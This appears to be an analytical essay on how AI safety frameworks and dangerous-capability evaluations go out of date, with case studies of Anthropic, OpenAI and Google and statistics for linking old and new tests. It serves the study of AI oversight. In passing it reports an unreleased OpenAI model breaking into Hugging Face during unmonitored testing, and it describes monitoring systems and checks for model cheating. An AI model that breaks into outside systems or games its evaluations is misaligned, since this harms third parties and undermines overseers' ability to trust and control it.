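Some of these revisions were substantive. Version 3.0 had defined a threshold for AI research partly in terms of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is more demanding because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. People then asked whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it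 down, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that it would not, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It is debatable whether this made the threshold more accurate or just harder to reach, but the company publicly revised an important threshold twice in a few months, partly in response to outside comments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes since the previous report, with separate entries for the AI research and weapons thresholds.

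Anthropic has also moved some of the material most likely to go out of date into the Roadmap, which it can update separately. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one Roadmap goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and removed it on 19 October. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. The original wording stays in a public archive, so anyone can check what Anthropic had promised.

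However, the recent pace of revision is weak evidence of how hard it was to revise the old policy. New documents often need corrections, and several of the recent changes were small. More importantly, the new policy is easier to revise partly because it contains fewer firm commitments. Anthropic now says that listing specific controls for future levels of capability is "overly rigid", and prefers to describe the kind of safety argument that a developer should make. The Roadmap contains goals, which the company can miss without breaching the policy.

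Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. The review will not cover substantive outcomes. A reviewer could check that a Risk Report came out every three to six months, that the company disclosed its redactions, and that the board received quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance. The policy no longer prescribes particular biology tests, so the reviewer would have no reason to object if staff replaced one. If this kind of audit does keep an outdated procedure in place at Anthropic, it will probably be the reporting schedule.

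### OpenAI's framework falls behind

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI had concluded it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI had issued a second version of the framework in the meantime.

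OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two developments that had made the company's safety work more urgent. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. There was also preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, quotes the company as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

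The most outdated part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was probably its rule on safeguards during development. The second version required safeguards for "High" models before release, but during development only for models that reached "Critical". A model below "Critical" could therefore do damage in testing without OpenAI breaking this rule. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

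Pachocki's explanation suggests a mistake rather than ossification. OpenAI seems to have learned that its rules were inadequate mostly because something went wrong. This would be a much better example of ossification than Anthropic's if OpenAI's staff had known for months that the framework was outdated and had held back because a revision would look bad, but nobody at the company appears to have said that this happened.

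The old framework was also still useful. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, the company used the same framework to classify Astra as its first "Critical" model, a decision that OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. It is sensible to keep an old rule in force until its replacement is ready, so an auditor who found the 2023 wording still in use that September should not have taken it as a sign of ossification.

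OpenAI also changed its practice before its document. Its new monitoring system examines every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within thirty minutes of worrying activity. The system adds roughly 20% to computing costs. From 7 August, eleven days before it announced the rewrite, OpenAI applied the system whenever Astra used tools. Anthropic's evaluators had also changed their autonomy tasks before the company updated its policy to match.

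An auditor checking a list of controls would object only to Anthropic's change, though, because OpenAI added a safeguard without dropping anything. If compliance audits work this way, developers may find it easy to add procedures and hard to remove them. The number of procedures would then keep growing, and outdated tests would still take up staff time.

It is still unclear what will replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines that call for developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published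 a full successor by early December, three and a half months after announcing the rewrite. That isn't especially slow compared with Anthropic, which took a year but wasn't responding to a break-in.

### Were auditors responsible?

None of these developers has blamed an auditor for keeping an outdated procedure in place. Karnofsky complains about people, inside and outside Anthropic, who saw the policy as a binding promise and were suspicious of any attempt to relax it. In the inequality above, this corresponds to qL, the expected loss from others reading a revision as a weakening. His account is decent evidence that this loss can be large even without an audit. It is almost no evidence about R, the cost of redoing audited work, because so few outsiders have audited compliance with these policies.

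Karnofsky counts the move towards external review among the improvements in version 3.0, but he also explains why a company might be nervous about it. A reviewer can comment publicly, and with great credibility, on information the company has to keep confidential. If the reviewer is unreasonable, the company can't easily respond, because it can't discuss the details. This is part of why Anthropic made external review compulsory only for redacted reports on extremely capable models, while trying it voluntarily before then. A company with this worry might well delay a revision it expected to have trouble explaining.

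A good independent reviewer could have helped Karnofsky in 2025. He wanted people to judge the changes to Anthropic's policy on their merits, but most of them knew little beyond what Anthropic chose to publish. A reviewer who had seen the security plans and the disputed evaluations could have said which parts of the old policy were distorting the work and which Anthropic merely found inconvenient.

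## Are outdated dangerous-capability evaluations kept for the sake of comparability?

Tests go out of date faster than the frameworks that require them. The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted thirteen months, but one of the company's hacking tests became nearly useless in less than six months. A developer may keep running such a test to compare new models with old ones, or because it expects an auditor to ask for the same results every time. Anthropic often gives its reasons for keeping or dropping a test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

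### How a test goes out of date

The hacking test was Cybench, a public set of 40 exercises taken from security competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports an average of 93% on the exercises Anthropic used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, had scored 60% and 79%. Opus 4.6 solved every exercise when given thirty attempts at each, so the test was saturated.

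A model may also have memorised a test's questions and answers in training if they were online. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 school mathematics competition, and Anthropic suspected that leaked answers had inflated the result. To outsiders, memorised answers can look the same as real ability. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the test. Anthropic avoids the problem in two of its newer biology tests by using unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics.

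Better elicitation can make an old result misleading even if the model stays the same. In one of Anthropic's AI research tests, the model has to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental tools.

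Sometimes the danger changes after the test is built. Anthropic designed its AI research tests to show whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, which was the threshold in its policy until February 2026. Models now reach the threshold if they could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The tests can't show whether a model has reached it, because their tasks take a person 40 hours at most.

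### What a passed test still shows

Most of Anthropic's dangerous-capability evaluations are what it calls rule-out tests. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have to know a lot of virology, so if it fails a virology test, Anthropic can rule the danger out. If the model passes, the test can no longer rule the danger out, but the result doesn't show that the danger exists, because making a weapon takes much more than knowledge.

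Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and that a dangerous model would pass the test 99% of the time. If only 20% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to about 35% and a fail lowers it to about 0.1%. If 95% of harmless models pass a few years later, a pass raises the chance from 10% to only 10.4%. The company can still correctly say that it cannot rule out the danger, but it could have said so before running the test.

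A saturated test is even less use for judging how large the danger is, because a slightly better model and a far better one both get full marks. Even where scores still vary, nobody knows how to convert them into estimates of harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. On Anthropic's set of questions about unusual biological engineering, biology PhDs averaged 14% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Anthropic can't say what a passing score should be, and worries that a series of small gains could hide the crossing of an important threshold.

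Anthropic confusingly calls a test saturated both when models have reached the top of its scale, as on Cybench, and when they have passed a mark Anthropic chose but still have room to improve. The Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam with images, is in the second group. Experts average 22%, Opus 4.6 scored 48%, and later models have come close to 60%. The test can no longer be used to rule out dangerous capabilities, but it can still show that one model knows more virology than another. The case for keeping a test like this is much stronger than the case for keeping Cybench.

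### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 lists ten kinds of biology evaluation, including questions about bioweapons and a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire them. Less than a year later, the biology tests listed for Opus 4.6 included neither. Anthropic said it had left out tests that the previous model had saturated and that could no longer rule a danger in or out.

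Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. The table shows what happened to some of the main tests over those seven months.

| Test | Opus 4.6 (February) | Opus 5 (July) | Mythos 5.1 (September) | Outcome and Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to obtain a virus (two tasks) | 0.79 and 0.90 | 0.80 and 0.87 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Kept; in February, mostly to compare with earlier models |
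| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 (updated version) | Kept, with an update to support newer models' settings |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | No reliable success | 7 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 1 of 10 on all five criteria | To be dropped; scores may not show whether a design would work |
| Kernel speedup, standard tools | 190× | 449× | Not run | Kept in July to show trends; then dropped as no longer important to the decision |
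| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 66% | 81% | Not run | Same as the kernel task |
| Cybench | 93% | Not reported | Not reported | Judged saturated in February |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 66% | Dropped | Dropped | Saturated |
| Exploiting flaws in Firefox 147 | – | 52% | 98% | Newer test, still in use |

The cyber tests changed fastest. By July, Anthropic had dropped both Cybench and CyberGym and was using five other tests, two of them new. One of these, ExploitGym, is harder than CyberGym because the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The Firefox test may not last much longer, since Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts.

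Anthropic took longer to drop its AI research tasks, which are the clearest example of an outdated test that a developer kept for comparability. In February it said that the tasks were no longer useful for ruling out the danger and that it was discontinuing them, but its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 still listed all six. In July it reported several of them again "for historical and trend comparison", and said that its decision about Opus 5 did not depend on them. It stopped running them with Mythos 5.1, about seven months after saying that it was discontinuing them.

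In July, Anthropic cut the tasks that no longer separated recent models. It kept those with no maximum score, along with the compiler task, which no model had yet passed. It also added a harder version of a task about speeding up the training of a small language model. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost level on the easy version, with speedups of 68.5 and 69.6, but on the hard version Opus 5 managed 14.2 and Mythos 5 only 8.4. This difference did not show up on the easy version, but keeping that version was fairly harmless because Anthropic ran both.

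By September, Anthropic had a different kind of test, CoBench, developed for its August Risk Report. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. CoBench is closer to the current threshold than the kernel task was, but outsiders can't rerun it because it uses Anthropic's private records.

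The biology tests changed least. In July, Anthropic said it had modified its three older tests only to keep them working with its tools. In September, it announced that it would retire the DNA test because it was increasingly concerned that the scores did not show whether a design would be biologically viable. It reported the results one more time "for completeness".

The same test also kept its "high concern" label while the level became far harder to reach. In July, a model reached it by evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, a model had to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. Anthropic did not explain the change. It may be a drafting mistake, and it hardly matters for a test that is about to disappear, but anyone who compared only the labels would have missed it.

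### The zone of ambiguity in biology

Anthropic says its biology results lie in a "zone of ambiguity", neither ruling out the danger nor confirming it. To resolve the ambiguity, the company needs to know what people can do with a model's help, and it has run several trials to find out.

In one evaluation, twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours devising a new biological method. Some had a Claude model and the others had only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had decided in advance that it would count a result as worrying only if there was a significant difference between the groups and there were some complete successes, so it did not treat the higher scores as evidence that the model had crossed its threshold.

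In another trial, experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Groups averaged 8.4 failures with Opus 4, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. They had two, four and three days respectively, so Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, or its groups may have needed more time. Anthropic used to regard an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal, but after consulting experts it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it believes better reflects the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in a laboratory. None of the three averages fell below either threshold, so the change has made no difference yet, but a future model will have to be considerably more helpful to trigger a warning.

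Both trials ended with a written plan. Anthropic doesn't know how much practical skill matters after that, and the experts it surveyed disagree about whether lack of skill is much of a barrier. This uncertainty is a good reason to support a wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, but Anthropic's was inconclusive, and new models keep coming out before such trials finish. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 in September and, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), another upgrade on 9 November. By the end of a four-month trial that began with Opus 5, two newer releases would have been available.

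A late trial result can still give the company strong evidence of danger, because if an old model greatly helped novices in the laboratory, newer models would probably help at least as much. But the company would learn little about newer models from finding that the old one hardly helped. Slow trials are therefore more useful for detecting danger than for providing reassurance. The quick tests used to be good for reassurance, but they are no longer useful for either purpose.

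Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway, but admits it has only a weak case for persuading other developers and governments to act, because it is uncertain.

### The dispute over Google's Deep Think

A developer can also keep relying on an old result instead of running a new test. Critics accused Google of doing this in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason for longer.

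The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 45.1% with Deep Think turned on, according to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6. The improvement was still very large. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

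The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had done additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentator's review, gives Google's corrected position, which was that the update had not triggered the framework's requirements but that Google had done extra testing and would share it shortly.

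A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that people spent the week using an unannounced model while Google cited the previous model's evaluation. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Google's first answer would have been weak even if Deep Think had still been running on Gemini 3 Pro. In Anthropic's kernel task, a better way of using the same model more than doubled its score, so evaluations run without Deep Think may understate what users can do with the model. Google had also treated Deep Think separately before. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Google was still testing the first Gemini 3 version of Deep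 Think for safety when it launched Gemini 3 Pro.

Outsiders can seldom settle such a dispute. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from 13 companies that develop or host models. None let a user fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system in use. A compliance reviewer with inside access could have found out within a day which model Deep Think was running on, then asked why an improvement of this size wasn't "material".

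### Why old tests survive

In February, Anthropic gave comparability as one reason for keeping some of its old biology tests, and in July it gave the same reason for its AI research tasks. It also kept two older scoring methods for an RNA sequence design test, partly for consistency with earlier cards and partly because human participants had been graded the same way. It improved the test by reporting newer scores alongside the older ones, because the newer scores better distinguished recent models.

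Score comparisons between models are less exact than they look. When Anthropic updated the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it published both sets of scores so that readers could see the effect. If a technical update can reverse the order of two models, a company loses little comparability by replacing the test, provided it can soundly link the old scores to the new ones.

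The lack of a better test is a more convincing explanation for biology. A computer can check in a sandbox whether an attack on a browser works, so researchers can keep writing harder cyber tests. Nobody can safely check a pathogen design by building it, which is probably much of the reason the virology tests have stayed in use longer than Cybench. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. OpenAI argued that certain safeguards for its GPT-5.3-Codex model applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability, though critics reject OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

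Anthropic also has little to gain from a better test of whether its models could help novices make known weapons. It already treats its recent models as if they could, and it notes that knowing exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place. Since Anthropic no longer bases any decisions on the old virology tests, keeping them does little harm, and replacing them may not be worth the effort.

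Cost and speed matter too, but they mostly explain why companies rely on quick automated tests in general. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model rather than weeks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one cyber test would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests and skipped the expert trials, reasoning that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. This saved work but carried a risk. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but it did worse when Anthropic asked both models to run a 24-hour protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while one run of Opus 5 delivered 17 and the other delivered none. The automated tests missed a weakness in this case, which is a safe error, but they could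 just as easily miss a strength.

Anthropic does not mention audits among its reasons for keeping these tests. This is only weak evidence that audits don't lead companies to keep outdated tests, because hardly anyone was doing compliance reviews at the time, and a company might not admit to keeping a bad test for an auditor's sake. The outside scrutiny that did take place favored moving away from the old tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic was relying on its small staff survey because most of its autonomy tests had saturated. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, it chose its own tasks and did not ask for the old ones. It also said that it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

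A compliance reviewer might have acted differently. If a control had required Anthropic to run all six AI research tasks before every release, the company would have been in breach in September, even though CoBench is closer to the current threshold.

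## How can an evaluation be replaced without losing comparability?

When Anthropic kept running its old AI research tasks to show a trend, it faced a problem that school testers have had for decades. A test has to change to stay useful, but a higher score may then only mean that the new test is easier. The usual remedy is a bridge study, in which testers give both tests to the same subjects and compare the results.

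### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since around 1970. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how the 1986 reading results were much worse than those of 1984 for 9-year-olds and 17-year-olds, but slightly better for 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that nothing like this had happened in NAEP in 18 years, and that investigating the anomaly had delayed the results by at least four months.

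NAEP had also changed how it tested. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups and a move from testing at three points in the school year to a single period in spring. In June 1988, an expert panel concluded that changes in test design and administration had caused the drop (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, objected that the declines were real.

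NAEP published the results in 1988 without comparing them to earlier years. Education Week (1990) reports that officials also agreed to test students during the 1988 assessment to find out whether the 1986 results were genuine. The report on that check, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), came out four years after the original test. Albert Beaton, who worked on both investigations, advised that year, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The Center for Assessment's *Don't Go Changing* quotes this advice, which testers still repeat.

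A strict rule against changing a test would ossify it. In a memo on trends in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), Andrew Ho accepts that changing a test makes progress harder to measure, but points out that leaving it alone weakens the basis for measuring what students are learning now. He proposes bridge studies at three levels. NAEP ended up with two assessments. One preserves direct comparisons in reading back to 1970–71, while the other follows what schools currently teach and has trends only from the early 1990s. The two trends don't quite match where they overlap.

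AI developers have some advantages over educational testers when comparing an old test with a new one. A developer can give the same model both tests from a fresh start, whereas a child who takes two tests in a row is tired and has had some practice by the second. A developer that has kept the model can also do this years later, but NAEP could not go back and test the nine-year-olds of 1984 as they were then.

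### How little an easy test measures

Linking two tests usually relies on item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty on the same scale. In a common version, the chance of success on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, P is one half.

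An item yields a²P(1 − P) of information about ability, where P is the model's probability of passing the item and a is how sharply the item distinguishes between ability levels. With a = 1, an item that a model passes half the time yields 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An item that it passes 98% of the time yields 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, about one thirteenth as much.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Suppose a test has 40 equally difficult items. If the model passes half of them, the total information is 10 and the standard error is about 0.32. If it passes 98%, the total is 0.78 and the standard error is about 1.13. The developer would need about 510 of these easy items to match the precision of 40 items that the model passes half the time. Items that are far too hard are just as uninformative, so a developer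 can't future-proof a test by making it nearly impossible.

The formula also makes saturated tests look better than they are. It assumes that every failure reflects a lack of ability, but some of the last 2% of items may be broken. In an example from METR (2026), if errors in a test capped every score at 98%, a measure of what models can do 99% of the time would be zero for every model.

### Linking two scales

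The zero point of an ability scale is arbitrary, so two tests built separately will give the same model different numbers. Suppose three models take both tests and a later model, D, takes only the new one.

| Model | Ability on old scale | Ability on new scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 2.7 (from the link) | 1.2 |

Each of the first three models scores 1.5 higher on the old scale, so adding 1.5 to a new score converts it to the old scale. Model D's 1.2 becomes 2.7. On an old item with a = 1 and b = 0, Model D would succeed with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.7)), or about 94%. The company can now say how far D is ahead of A without having given D the old test. It also measures D better, since a new item whose difficulty matches D's ability yields about four times as much information as that old item.

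Real links are less exact. If each of the six ability estimates had an independent standard error of 0.3, the shift would have a standard error of about 0.24, and any shift from 1.0 to 2.0 would be plausible. The two scales may also have units of different sizes, in which case the link needs a slope as well as a shift. An error in the slope matters a lot for Model D because it is well beyond the models used to build the link. If one unit on the new scale were worth 0.8 on the old one, D would be at about 2.4, not 2.7.

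A company that keeps an old test for comparability risks losing that comparability if it waits too long to build the bridge to a new one. Once all its recent models pass 98% of the old items, their old-scale estimates will be too imprecise to link to the new test. It could use weaker models instead, but these may fail nearly everything on the new test. The company needs models that can do part of both tests, and it is most likely to have them shortly before the old test saturates.

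### METR's revised task suite

METR has done this with its best-known measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR fits nearly the same curve as above, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

In January, METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks, added 73 and changed 53 others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It then estimated new horizons for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

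| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the horizon estimates for weaker models and raised them for stronger ones, which widened the gap between them. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but considers the better suite worth the slight change in what it measures.

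Without the reruns, a reader might have compared GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes on the old suite with Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the new one and concluded that horizons had grown 2.3-fold between the two models. When both models are measured on the same suite, the increase is 2.1-fold on the old suite and 1.5-fold on the new one.

METR also tried to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences could be noise, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both versions of the software, and each model's results were very similar. METR concluded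 that the software accounted for a fairly small share of the overall changes. It couldn't have known this if it had changed the tasks and the software together and compared only the final numbers.

This kind of bridge takes considerable work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes about a thousand runs and usually at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. A company replacing a single biology test would need far fewer runs. The bridge adds to the rework, but it should make reviewers less likely to misread the replacement as a weakening. The extra work seems worthwhile for an important test but not for a minor one.

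Even a good bridge between old and new evaluations may not last long. METR (2026) reported in February that the expanded suite was already nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction cut some of them by 20%, so the later figures in the table are probably somewhat high. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

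METR published another update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The January version had lasted less than ten months. If a company has to replace a test this often, the errors accumulate. Three successive links between versions, each with a standard error of 0.24, have a combined standard error of about 0.42.

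### Joining many benchmarks at once

Even when nobody has planned a bridge between tests, statisticians can sometimes build one afterwards if enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It leaves out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since these do little to connect one test to another.

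Their formula has the same shape as the one for a single item, but applies to a whole benchmark. A model's predicted score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope for that benchmark. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A computer then took a few seconds to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores.

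GPT-4 came out at 1.60 on the joint scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula converts these values to scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, so two and a half years of progress amount to ten percentage points on the old test. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year on the joint scale, so the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 equals nearly two years of progress at that rate.

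The formula fit fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability estimates also tracked METR's time horizons closely, with an R² of 0.85. This is some evidence that the scale is meaningful, though many of the underlying tests cover similar skills.

The method has two weaknesses for dangerous-capability evaluations. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. A developer replacing a saturated test would be linking to such a benchmark. The method also needs many models with published scores on many tests, but companies keep some dangerous-capability tests private, for good reasons, and often run them only on their own models. An outside statistician would have little data for linking the tests, so the developer has to run the bridge itself or let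 an auditor do it.

### Where links break down

When an evaluation is replaced, some old models can no longer be rerun on the new version. METR did not rerun 19 of its 33 models, some because the public could no longer use them and others because they were too primitive for the new software or too far behind the frontier to matter. It therefore has no new estimates for any model from before 2023, and its long-run trend joins old estimates to new ones. Losing access to old models is mostly a problem for outsiders, because a developer can store its own models and probably should keep at least a few for reruns.

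Changes in elicitation, like the experimental tools in Anthropic's kernel task, cause a subtler problem. If a company gives an old model the old test with the old tools, and a new model the new test with better tools, the link between the tests will mix the effects of changing the model, the test and the tools. Running the old model with the new tools as well would separate them. This extra run might also show that the old model was more dangerous than the company believed at release. That would be useful to know, but the possibility may make some companies reluctant to do the run.

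The hardest problem is that the two tests may measure different abilities. In a simple check for this, school testers sort the items into three groups (old test only, new test only, and both) and compare how strongly items correlate within and across the groups. If new items correlate much more strongly with each other than with old ones, the test has probably changed too much, and it is more honest to end the old trend and start a new one.

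AI evaluations will often fail this check. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. In METR's November update, models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, even though AI had kept improving rapidly at tasks that a computer can check. Shifting or rescaling a score for writing code can't turn it into a score for judgement. A multiple-choice virology exam and a trial of laboratory work probably also measure such different abilities that a company shouldn't try to link their scores. It can still run both for a while and report them separately.

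Even when the link between two tests is sound, the threshold still has to be converted. Using the two scales above, suppose the company's rule was to add safeguards once a model passed half of the old items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. That threshold corresponds to an ability of 0 on the old scale and −1.5 on the new one. If the new items also have a = 1 and b = 0 on their own scale, a model at that level would pass only about 18% of them. A company that switched to this harder test but kept the 50% rule would raise its threshold by 1.5 units and so loosen its framework, perhaps without anyone noticing. Model B would pass 73% of the old items but only 38% of the new ones, so the rule would no longer require safeguards for it.

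Converting the threshold to 18% would avoid this, but only if the original 50% made sense. If staff chose 50% because it was a round number, 18% would be just as arbitrary. The alternative is to ask experts to set a new threshold, as Anthropic did for its virus protocols. This is slower and the result is easier to dispute, but it addresses the danger directly.

Thresholds also require more exact measurements than trends do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the completion times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. A company could therefore be fairly sure how fast its models were improving and still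 not know whether they had passed a four-hour threshold.

Equal steps on a scale also do not always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that there is no good scale for AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. If so, framework developers should be wary of rules that trigger safeguards after a fixed gain in score.

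One way to avoid these problems is to define the threshold without mentioning a test. Anthropic's AI research threshold depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so the company could replace the kernel task with CoBench without changing the threshold. The drawback is that people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. Anthropic stated in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's redacted report on the company that Anthropic seemed to have already met it.

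## Do audits favour methods that are easy to defend over methods that work?

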